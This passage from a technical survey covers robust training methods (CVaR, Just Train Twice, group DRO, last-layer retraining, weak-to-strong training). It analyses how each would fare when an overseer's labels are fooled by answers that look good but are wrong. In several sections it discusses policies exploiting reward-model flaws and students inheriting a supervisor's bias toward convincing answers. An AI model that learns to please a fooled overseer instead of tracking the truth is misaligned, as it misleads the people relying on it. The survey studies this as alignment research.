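Distributionally robust optimisation does not need groups. One version minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance for the average of the worst outcomes. The developer chooses a fraction α, and training minimises the average loss of the α-fraction of examples with the highest losses. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the objective as

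$$\max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1, \quad q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

The last condition caps the weight of any single example. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.05, no weight can exceed 1/50, so the maximum comes from weighting the 50 examples with the highest losses equally. If every group makes up at least 5% of the data, no group can have a higher average loss than those 50 examples. Lowering their average loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst group's loss, without requiring group labels.

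The method must prepare for every subset of that size, and most subsets don't match a group that anyone cares about. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got their best result with α = 0.2. The set of high-loss images kept changing during training. Images of waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the set, which at some points included as few as a fifth of all such images.

The overseer's labels make the changing selection a bigger problem. In the batch of 1,000, a model that follows appearance disagrees with 30 labels, 11 of them correct. A model that tracks the truth disagrees with 58 labels, all of them wrong. If training moved the model from appearance towards truth, the selected examples would come to consist of the overseer's mistakes, and further training would push the model back towards appearance. The objective also favours appearance. If each disagreement counts as a loss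 of 1, the average loss on the worst 50 examples is 0.6 for the model that follows appearance and 1.0 for the model that tracks the truth.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice selects its examples once and then leaves the selection alone. It has two stages:

1. Train a first model on average loss for a limited number of passes, $T$, and collect every training example that it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues call this the error set.
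2. Train a second model from the start on the same data, with each example in the error set repeated $\lambda$ times.

The first model must stop training early, because with enough training it would memorise the whole training set and leave no errors to collect. A briefly trained model tends to learn the easy shortcut first, so its errors include many of the examples on which the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when $T$ was between 40 and 60 passes and worse outside that range.

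Liu and colleagues tested it on the three datasets above and on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the spurious feature is the mention of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
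| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO, ranging from about half on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments figure is less impressive than it looks, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments alone did about as well as group DRO. Just Train Twice also lowered overall accuracy, for example from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

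Keeping the error set fixed seems to matter. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% when they updated the set every 10 passes, 72.1% when they updated it every 20, and 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

The error set is a crude selection even when all the labels are right. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. Figures from Liu and colleagues imply that more than half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. They think the first model misclassified these because waterbirds are only 23% of the training data. Without these images, the final worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

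It hardly matters which images from a group are in the set. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%. This robustness depends on correct labels, which ensure that any waterbird on land has the same effect on training. But among bad answers that look good, correctly and incorrectly labeled examples push the model in opposite directions.

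### Tuning requires a set with group labels

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues used them to choose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings. They trained many versions and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, whose examples all had group labels. They tuned the other methods in the table the same way.

When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are below those for average-loss training in the table. CVaR fell to 62.0% and 36.1%.

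The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the original set (119 images) gave 86.9%, and a twentieth gave 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth was still 993 images, and the result held at 82.2%. But these sets may be unusually favourable. Delzer and Bender observe that papers introducing such methods often validate on data with plenty of minority examples. They find that when the validation data have the same skew as the training data, the few minority examples make tuning unreliable.

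Validation with an overseer's labels would select the settings that best reproduce the overseer's judgment. Validation could use a trusted set instead, since choosing among a few settings requires far fewer labels than training does. But misleading cases are rare. At π = 5%, a random trusted set of 119 answers would contain about six of them, and a single changed prediction would move accuracy on those six by 17 percentage points.

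### Upweighting disagreements with an overseer

The effect of running Just Train Twice on cheap labels depends on what the first model has learned. The table shows the method applied to the batch of 1,000 answers.

| First model | Slips in the error set | Misleading cases with right labels | Misleading cases with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows appearance | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Tracks the truth | 19 | 0 | 39 |

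A first model that follows appearance makes the same mistakes as the overseer, so it has low loss on the 39 misleading cases with wrong labels, and they stay out of the error set. The only misleading cases in the error set are the 11 that the overseer labelled correctly, and upweighting them pushes training towards the truth.

This can help even when the overseer is usually fooled. Consider the 40 bad answers that look good. Before upweighting, 36 labels call them good and 4 call them bad. If each of the 4 counts λ times, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones once λ exceeds 9. The slips gain weight as well, but they are spread among many correct labels. Among the 600 good answers that look good, 12 wrong labels compete with 588 correct ones, and the correct ones prevail as long as λ stays below 49. If $s$ is the rate of slips on ordinary cases, λ must satisfy

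$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} < \lambda < \frac{1-s}{s}$$

Such a λ exists whenever $1-\varepsilon > s$, meaning the overseer catches misleading cases more often than they err on ordinary ones. The earlier threshold of ε = 0.5 does not apply here because it depends on all misleading cases getting equal extra weight, and here only the correctly labelled ones get extra weight.

The advantage is fragile, however, because it depends on a first model that knows nothing about quality. Suppose instead that the first model judges a fraction $t$ of misleading cases by their quality and the rest by appearance, regardless of which ones the overseer got right. The error set then includes wrongly labelled misleading cases in proportion to $t\varepsilon$ and correctly labelled ones in proportion to $(1-t)(1-\varepsilon)$. The correctly labelled ones are in the majority only if

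$$t < 1-\varepsilon$$

At ε = 0.9, if the first model judges more than 10% of the misleading cases by quality, no value of λ makes the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. If the first model judges every case correctly, all 58 examples in the error set have wrong labels, and retraining teaches the second model to copy the overseer's mistakes. A capable language model may already judge quality well before any training on approval, so upweighting its errors is riskier than upweighting a weak model's errors.

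A developer might therefore want to make the first model more superficial. Learning from Failure, a related method in Liu and colleagues' comparison, does something similar with a loss function that concentrates the first model on examples it already fits well. A second model trains alongside it, with more weight on the examples the first model fits poorly. With correct labels, Learning from Failure did worse than Just Train Twice, with worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA. Its deliberate bias could be more useful with cheap labels, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

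The arithmetic also assumes that the second model learns general rules. A large network may instead memorise the upweighted slips, which make up 19 of the 30 selected examples in the better case. A developer can't find the right λ from the cheap labels alone, because the lower limit depends on ε. The main experiments in *Just Train Twice* included no deliberately wrong labels, so they don't show how large these effects are.

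### Group DRO with preference data

Several researchers have applied distributionally robust methods to training on human preferences. The three experiments described here address different problems, and none includes deliberately wrong labels.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, consider known groups, such as people in different countries, that prefer different answers. Their method, a direct alignment algorithm, minimises the loss of the worst-served group. It uses the exponential weight update described above, with a correction for group size because it draws examples from large groups more often. It also adds the person's group to the prompt, so the policy can give different answers to different groups. Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-served groups on survey data about global opinions.

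In that setting every label is right by the standards of the person who gave it. A minority group that is poorly served by ordinary training has real preferences, and giving the group extra weight helps satisfy them. The method would treat a group of easily fooled overseers the same way, training the policy to satisfy their mistaken judgments.

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, observed that reinforcement learning quickly raises the reward on easy examples and neglects hard ones. Nobody has labelled these groups, so their method infers them during training. It adds a small classifier to the critic, which estimates how much reward a response will earn. The classifier sorts responses into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible. The policy then learns to earn a high overall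 reward while keeping that difference small.

A second component varies the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is stronger for responses that probably belong to the high-reward group, to discourage the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model, and weaker for the others.

Zheng and colleagues compared this method with versions of group DRO and Just Train Twice that used the same inferred groups. Their group DRO maximises the worse group's average reward. Their version of Just Train Twice maximises the overall reward plus 0.01 times the worse group's reward. This version has no error set and doesn't train twice, so its results are weak evidence about the original procedure.

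All the policies started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The opponent was a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses to dialogue prompts testing either harmlessness or helpfulness, and pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses against the opponent.

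| Task | Group DRO | Just Train Twice variant | Zheng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 31.0 / 47.3 / 21.7 | 32.1 / 47.8 / 20.1 | 40.4 / 33.7 / 25.9 |
| Helpfulness | 20.9 / 65.5 / 13.6 | 23.4 / 66.0 / 10.6 | 29.5 / 63.8 / 6.8 |
| Summaries | 25.9 / 50.3 / 22.8 | 27.9 / 48.9 / 23.2 | 34.1 / 48.2 / 17.7 |

Both adapted methods beat ordinary training on all three tasks. The margins on summaries were small (3.1 points for group DRO and 4.7 for the Just Train Twice variant), and Zheng and colleagues give no error bars for them. Their own method had the largest margin on every task, although on harmlessness it also lost more often than the other two because it tied less often.

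These results show that attention to low-reward responses can improve a judge's ratings of a policy, but not that it makes the policy more truthful. The reward model is likely to score a misleading response highly, so the classifier would tend to put it in the high-reward group, where the worst-group term has no effect on it. GPT-4 judged the responses without reference answers. For their own method, Zheng and colleagues also asked people to judge, and the people largely agreed with GPT-4. This agreement can't rule out a shared mistake, because both judges saw only the responses.

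The variable penalty could be more relevant to misleading cases, since it restrains the policy where the reward is already high. Without the group-based term, it beat ordinary training by small margins, with 23.4% wins and 19.5% losses on helpfulness and 31.1% wins and 30.1% losses on harmlessness. But the penalty would restrain good high-reward responses as much as misleading ones.

### Robust reward models without groups

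*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies robust training to the reward model to help it stay accurate on prompts unlike those in its training data. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of comparisons, finds the weights within a fixed distance ρ of equal weights that give the highest loss, and trains on the reweighted batch. Setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary training.

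Under the distance they mainly use, the worst reweighting moves a total weight of ρ from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the comparison with the highest. In a batch of ten, each comparison starts with a weight of 0.1. At ρ = 0.2, the weight of the comparison with the highest loss rises to 0.3, and the weights of the two with the lowest losses drop to zero. At ρ = 1, a single comparison has all the weight.

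Suppose the reward model scores the better response two points higher in all ten pairs, but the overseer chose the worse response in one of them. That pair then has the highest loss. Each pair's push on the scores is its weight times the probability the model assigns to the response the overseer rejected. The one wrong label therefore supplies 45% of the total push under ordinary training and 76% at ρ = 0.2.

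Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

| ρ | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
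| 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

A small amount of robustness (ρ = 0.2) raised accuracy on reasoning by 4.6 points. Average accuracy rose by 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors. On the harder chat comparisons, accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and fell further at every setting. Reliance on appearance would produce this systematic preference for the worse response, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

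Mandal and colleagues attribute the collapse at high ρ to the model having to prepare for too wide a range of shifts. Training may also have concentrated on mislabelled comparisons, but their results with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm, count against wrong labels as the whole cause. With the same 400,000 comparisons, DPO's accuracy on held-out data from the same source rose from 60.9% in ordinary training to 64.5% at ρ = 1. On two other datasets, the best results came at intermediate values of ρ.

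Mandal and colleagues treat wrong labels as a separate problem and cite other methods for it. One of these methods assumes that every label has the same probability of being flipped. That assumption is reasonable for careless slips, but it does not describe an overseer whose errors cluster on answers that look better than they are.

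## Weak-to-strong training when the supervisor's data are imbalanced

Weak-to-strong training lets researchers choose what the supervisor learns from and check its labels against the truth. Chenruo Liu, Yijun Dong and Qi Lei do this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* Their supervisor, the teacher, learns from a small labelled dataset and then labels a larger one for the student. Either dataset may contain too few minority examples. The minority share is π_ℓ in the teacher's labelled data and π_u in the student's unlabelled data. The student's gain is how much it outperforms its teacher.

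### How the teacher's errors reach the student

The theory covers regression, where a model predicts a number. It separates core features, which determine the right answer, from group features, which show only whether an example belongs to the majority or the minority. Liu, Dong and Lei give the example of cows, which usually stand in pastures, and camels, which usually stand in deserts. The core features describe the animal, and the group features indicate whether the background is typical for it.

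Teacher and student each fit a linear layer on top of pretrained features. Both can represent the true answer exactly, but the teacher's features mix animal and background more heavily, so the teacher needs more labelled examples to learn the same rule. For large datasets, Liu, Dong and Lei give the teacher's expected error as

$$E_{\text{teacher}} = \sigma^2\gamma\left(p_T + (\pi_t-\pi_\ell)^2\,\frac{\|\mu_T\|^2}{s^2}\right)$$

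- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random noise in the teacher's training labels.
- $\gamma$ is the number of core features divided by the number of labelled examples.
- $p_T$ is one more than the number of group features the teacher uses.
- $\pi_t$ is the minority share in the test data, which is 1 for a test on the minority alone and 0.5 for a balanced test.
- $\mu_T$ is the distance between the two groups in the teacher's group features, and $s^2$ is the variance within a group.

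The first term in the bracket comes from noisy labels, and the second comes from testing on a different mix of groups than the teacher learned from.

The student's error has the same two parts, plus a small term that becomes negligible when unlabelled examples are plentiful:

$$E_{\text{student}} \approx \sigma^2\gamma\left(p_{TS} + \frac{\|(\pi_u-\pi_\ell)\,\mu_T + (\pi_t-\pi_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\|^2}{s^2}\right)$$

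The matrix $\Xi$ measures how much the teacher's and student's group features overlap, and $\mu_S$ is the student's counterpart of $\mu_T$. $p_{TS}$ equals 1 when there is no overlap, grows as the overlap grows, and never exceeds $p_T$. The student therefore filters out some of the teacher's label noise, and it filters out more when the overlap is smaller.

The effect of imbalance is easiest to see with no overlap, where the student's bracket reduces to $1 + (\pi_u-\pi_\ell)^2\|\mu_T\|^2/s^2$. A straight line fitted to noisy points is most reliable near the middle of the data, because a small slope error becomes a large prediction error further out. The same is true of the teacher's predictions along its group features. A student without those features can't copy the slope, so it learns the teacher's average error over the unlabelled data. The slope errors cancel in that average when π_u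 equals π_ℓ, because the two datasets then have the same middle. Otherwise, an average error proportional to π_u − π_ℓ remains, and its square gives the second term in the formula.

The table uses invented values of π_ℓ = 0.05, $p_T$ = 5 and $\|\mu_T\|^2/s^2$ = 40, and assumes no overlap and a test on the minority only. Errors are in units of $\sigma^2\gamma$.

| Minority share in unlabelled data (π_u) | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
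|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41.1 | 1.0 | 40.1 |
| 0.20 | 41.1 | 1.9 | 39.2 |
| 0.50 | 41.1 | 9.1 | 32.0 |

Balancing the unlabelled data makes this student worse, even on the minority. The teacher is least reliable on the added minority examples, and the student learns from its answers to them. Balancing the student's data would help if the teacher had learned from balanced data. When the two models' group features do overlap, the best π_u can differ noticeably from π_ℓ.

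Without overlap, the formula also gives the student the same error on both groups. Balancing the unlabelled data in the table would raise the majority's error to 9.1 as well, so a student can have equal accuracy across groups and still have its teacher's bias.

Liu, Dong and Lei also conclude that the student can do worse than its teacher on a balanced test. In their example, π_ℓ = 0.4 and π_u = 0.1. With $p_T$ = 5 and the groups far apart ($\|\mu_T\|^2/s^2$ = 100), their formulas give an error of 6 for the teacher and 10 for the student. But the same formula gives the teacher an error of 21 on the majority and 41 on the minority, so its error on a balanced test, which is half of each, should be 31. The derivation squares the minority share at a step where a mixture of two groups requires the share itself. If the student's features carry no information about the group, the main conclusion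 still holds after this step is corrected, since the gain still shrinks as π_u moves away from π_ℓ. But the corrected gain on a balanced test is then always positive, so the claim that students can do worse than their teachers needs other evidence.

### The experiments on images

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the prediction with five pretrained image networks, which they paired as teachers and students. They froze each network and trained only its final linear layer. Besides Waterbirds, they used three datasets:

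- BFFHQ contains photographs of faces. The task is to tell young from old, and gender is the spurious feature. The minority share is 0.5%.
- BG-COCO, which they built themselves, shows cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The minority share is 5%, as in Waterbirds.
- ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object, each normally on a background typical of its kind. The imbalanced version has no minority examples, and the dataset has no clearly defined worst group.

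For each dataset, they also made a balanced training set and a balanced test set. They then kept the teacher's data the same and raised the minority share in the student's data. Because the teacher stays the same, a smaller gain means a less accurate student. The table shows how many of the ten pairs moved in the predicted direction.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher: average gain rose | Balanced teacher: worst-group gain rose | Imbalanced teacher: average gain fell | Imbalanced teacher: worst-group gain fell |
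|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

More minority examples improved the student's worst-group accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons with a balanced teacher, but reduced it in 22 of 30 with an imbalanced teacher. The reduction, which is the surprising half of the prediction, is a tendency with many exceptions. The comparisons also share networks and datasets, so they are not independent tests.

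In oversight, π_ℓ would be the share of misleading cases among the examples an overseer learned from. An overseer who has seen few misleading cases may do badly at labeling a stream full of them, and a developer who deliberately collected more such cases would pass on more of the overseer's mistakes. Training on approval can also raise π_u unintentionally, as in the earlier batch.

### Retraining on confident examples

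When the shares differ, Liu, Dong and Lei propose a repair that uses no group labels during training:

1. Train the student on the teacher's labels as usual.
2. Keep the fraction of the unlabelled examples on which the student is most confident, meaning that its predicted probabilities have the lowest entropy.
3. Retrain the student on those examples with the teacher's labels, using generalised cross-entropy.

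If the student gives the teacher's label a probability $P$, generalised cross-entropy is

$$\ell_q = \frac{1-P^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0, generalised cross-entropy becomes the ordinary loss, $-\log P$. At $q$ = 1 it is $1-P$. Under the ordinary loss, an example pushes up the score of its label with strength $1-P$. Generalised cross-entropy multiplies that push by $P^q$, so the two losses differ most on labels that the student finds implausible. The table compares them at $q$ = 0.7.

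| Probability of the teacher's label | Ordinary loss | Push | Generalised loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 0.04 |

A label to which the student assigns a 1% probability has the strongest influence on training under the ordinary loss, but almost none under the generalised loss. The generalised loss therefore protects the student from the teacher's blatant mistakes, as long as the student is right when the two disagree.

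Liu, Dong and Lei compared the retrained student with the ordinary one in 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of imbalance. The retrained student had higher average accuracy in 67. In the other three, the teacher's training data were imbalanced and the same masked autoencoder was one of the two models. Worst-group accuracy rose in relative terms by 21.14% on Waterbirds, 3.81% on BFFHQ and 7.73% on BG-COCO (a rise from 50% to 60% would count as 20%).

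The results differ greatly between the two kinds of imbalance, which the overall figures don't show. The last two columns show how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy the method loses when it retrains on all the examples instead of the confident ones, or when it uses the ordinary loss.

| Dataset | Imbalanced data | Relative improvement | Loss without confidence selection | Loss without generalised cross-entropy |
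|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Student's | 10.12% | 3.57 | 5.15 |
| Waterbirds | Teacher's | 32.15% | 8.58 | 2.39 |
| BFFHQ | Student's | 4.06% | 2.75 | 4.34 |
| BFFHQ | Teacher's | 3.57% | 3.73 | 1.90 |
| BG-COCO | Student's | 11.76% | 6.26 | 3.79 |
| BG-COCO | Teacher's | 3.71% | 5.44 | 1.46 |

When the teacher's data were imbalanced, choosing confident examples mattered more than the loss function on all three datasets. On Waterbirds, the method also improved worst-group accuracy more than the auxiliary confidence loss, a remedy from Burns and colleagues that reinforces the student's own confident predictions. Its average relative improvement was 3.4 to 3.9 percentage points higher.

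The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Liu, Dong and Lei tried up to 14 combinations of $q$ and the fraction of examples kept, while ordinary training had no such settings to tune. When they needed a validation set, they used a fifth of the balanced test set. For Waterbirds, that is about 360 images with true labels and groups of equal size. Like Just Train Twice, the method may therefore still need a trusted set for tuning.

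### Selecting errors or selecting confidence

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassifies. By contrast, retraining on confident examples drops those the student is unsure about, and generalised cross-entropy then gives less weight to labels the student disagrees with. Learning from Failure uses the same loss to make its first model more biased. On Waterbirds, a biased model disagrees with the true labels of images that don't fit the shortcut, so giving those labels less weight strengthens the shortcut. Liu, Dong and Lei argue that the loss serves a different purpose in their method, because the teacher's labels are often wrong and the selection has already removed most of the unclear examples.

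When the labels come from an overseer, either approach can help or harm, depending on what the model has already learned. The table uses the same batch of 1,000 answers as before.

| What the model follows | Labels it disagrees with | More weight on them | Less weight on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 19 slips and 11 correct labels on misleading cases | Can push training towards the truth | Removes the evidence against appearance |
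| Truth | 19 slips and 39 wrong labels on misleading cases | Teaches the overseer's mistakes | Protects the model from them |

A developer who knew which row applied could pick the right method. The weak labels can't show which row applies, because a model that follows appearance matches them more often than one that tracks the truth.

With a teacher trained on imbalanced data and balanced unlabelled data, Liu, Dong and Lei found that the examples on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority, and that the teacher had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Selecting examples by confidence therefore lowers π_u and brings it closer to π_ℓ, in line with the theory, but it improves the labels partly by discarding minority examples.

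If it worked perfectly on the batch and removed all 50 misleading cases, the share of wrong labels would fall from 5.8% to 2%. But quality and appearance agree on all 950 remaining answers, so nothing in the data would favour a model that tracks quality over one that tracks appearance. Removing the misleading cases amounts to setting the weight λ to zero in the earlier inequality, λπ(1 − 2ε) > $c$. That is better than a positive weight when ε is above 0.5, but the model would still track appearance as long as quality is harder to learn. The gains on Waterbirds suggest that the pretrained networks already represented the birds well enough for a linear layer to use those representations once the misleading labels were gone. A reward model would need to start with a similarly good representation of answer quality.

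The selection may also fail to remove misleading cases. A waterbird on land plausibly lowers the confidence of a student that detects both the bird and the background, because the two signals conflict. But a student that scores answers only by appearance gets no such conflict, so it could be most confident about the most polished wrong answers, and the selection would keep them with their wrong labels.

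### When the supervisor is fooled rather than inexperienced

Liu, Dong and Lei assume that the noise in the teacher's training labels averages out to zero, and they prove that a teacher with unlimited labelled data would learn the truth exactly. As the labelled data grow, $\gamma$ shrinks, and the errors of both teacher and student shrink with it. The theory therefore fits an overseer who has had too little practice with reliable feedback, but not one who keeps falling for misleading appearances, because ten times as many comparisons from that person would contain ten times as many wrong labels.

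Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop the assumption that a supervisor's errors average out. They measure squared error and study students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a linear layer on frozen features. In their main case, a supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it cannot, $e_{\text{out}}$. With $A$ for the error the student would make even if it learned from true labels,

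$$E_{\text{supervisor}} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad E_{\text{student}} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

The student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Its own error is the inherited part plus $A$. Suppose that the supervisor's error is 5 and $A$ is 0.5. If the student can represent only 1 of the 5, its error is 1.5. If it can represent all 5, its error is 5.5, which is worse than the supervisor's.

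This is discouraging for oversight, because a capable language model can presumably represent how convincing an answer looks to a hurried reader, and so would inherit the supervisor's bias towards convincing answers. A less capable student might not pick up the bias, but it would probably also have a larger $A$.

Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data alone cannot tell a developer whether weak labels will help. They construct two situations with the same inputs and the same labels from two supervisors, but different true answers. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student's error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. Without verified labels, no procedure can reliably tell the two situations apart. A limited number of verified labels can show whether weak labels will help, and the number needed depends on the directions in which the candidate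 students disagree rather than on the full size of the student's representation. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for linear regression: a student can filter out a teacher's random noise, but a structural gap in what the teacher can represent limits how well the student can perform.

Experiments on medical images give mixed support to the idea that systematic label errors harm students more than random ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares students trained on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, with students trained on true labels corrupted at random at the same error rate. It measures their performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On the PCAM and ISIC 2019 datasets, where 27.2% and 20.5% of labels were wrong, BiomedCLIP's errors lowered AUC by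 0.08 to 0.20 more than random errors did. On a set of chest X-rays with 28.3% wrong labels, BiomedCLIP's errors lowered AUC by 0.027 to 0.044 less than random errors did. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much label errors harm a student.

### Evidence from language models

Liu, Dong and Lei tested only image networks. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, also test language models, and they study a broader mismatch in which the teacher learns from one kind of data and labels another. In their image experiments, when a teacher trained on ordinary photographs labelled corrupted ones, the student did worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 types of corruption. The example with π_ℓ = 0.4 provides no such evidence.

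Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first learns from examples on which all the teachers agree. Training then alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the weight on each teacher, to bring the student's predictions and the weighted labels closer together. In one test, small language models learned from comparisons about helpfulness and then labelled comparisons about harmlessness for a model 14 times their size. Jeon and colleagues report a 33% improvement over the best alternative on preference tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

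RAVEN relies on different teachers making different mistakes. The teachers in its basic version differ only in the random seed used in training, but their performance under a shift varied enough for weighting them to make a difference. Human overseers who are misled by the same appearance, as the evaluators of programs described earlier seem to have been, would agree on misleading cases, so RAVEN's first stage would treat those cases as easy.

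*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) comes closer to misleading cases. It tests methods for drawing out what a language model knows without using labels, including on data where some feature other than truth is prominent. On two tasks, judging mathematical solutions and detecting malicious scripts, it also varies the balance of correct and incorrect examples in the training data, but not the balance of ordinary and misleading ones. One remedy it tests combines these methods with training on easier problems, in the hope that those problems will rule out spurious features.

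Other researchers select which of a weak supervisor's labels to use. *DC-W2S* (2026) does so for reward models that score the steps of biological reasoning. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network that uses the supervisor's final hidden state to predict whether its label is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the supervisor's labels on a different set of questions in the same format. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

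The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions for the largest student in each of two model families. "Confident labels" are those to which the teacher gave a high probability, whereas Liu, Dong and Lei use the student's confidence.

| Training labels | OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random teacher labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
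| Confident labels | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Labels chosen by the trained network | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Across eight students, the selected labels did significantly better than true labels once, significantly worse twice, and about the same five times. Uzunoğlu and colleagues note that methods based on a model's outputs often place high trust in confident errors. Their network avoids some of these errors because it learns from verified answers to recognize the teacher's mistakes from the teacher's internal states. It transferred well to new questions in the same format but less well between different kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

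The main results are averages over whole benchmarks, so a failure on rare cases would barely change them. A selector can reach a high average by keeping correct labels on ordinary questions and rejecting every misleading one. The student would then have clean labels but no examples in which a convincing answer is wrong. For the student to learn to tell such answers from correct ones, the selector would have to keep the few misleading cases that the supervisor judged correctly. It can learn to recognise those cases only if its own verified examples include some.

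## Last-layer retraining on a small verified set

A developer with a few hundred verified examples can also train part of the model on them directly. Because a large network would soon memorise so few examples, last-layer retraining refits only the final linear layer and freezes the rest. In a ResNet-50 with two classes, that layer has about 4,000 of the network's more than 20 million parameters.

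### Deep feature reweighting

The standard version is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues carry out as follows:

1. Train the network on average loss, using all the training data and no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. For each image in a held-out set, record the features, meaning the numbers that the frozen network passes to its last layer. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them.
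3. Build a balanced set $B$ from held-out images with group labels. Keep every image in the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to the balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

With features $h_i$ and labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, step 4 solves

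$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top h_i + b)}\right) + \kappa \sum_j |w_j|$$

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the new layer ignores unnecessary features. The penalty's strength $\kappa$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the held-out set, choose the $\kappa$ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on the whole set.

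LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, count 133 images in the smallest held-out group of Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA's. A set balanced across the four groups therefore has 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA, equal to 11% and 0.4% of the training data. But to build these balanced sets, the developer needs group labels on the full held-out sets, and CelebA's has 19,867 images.

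| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

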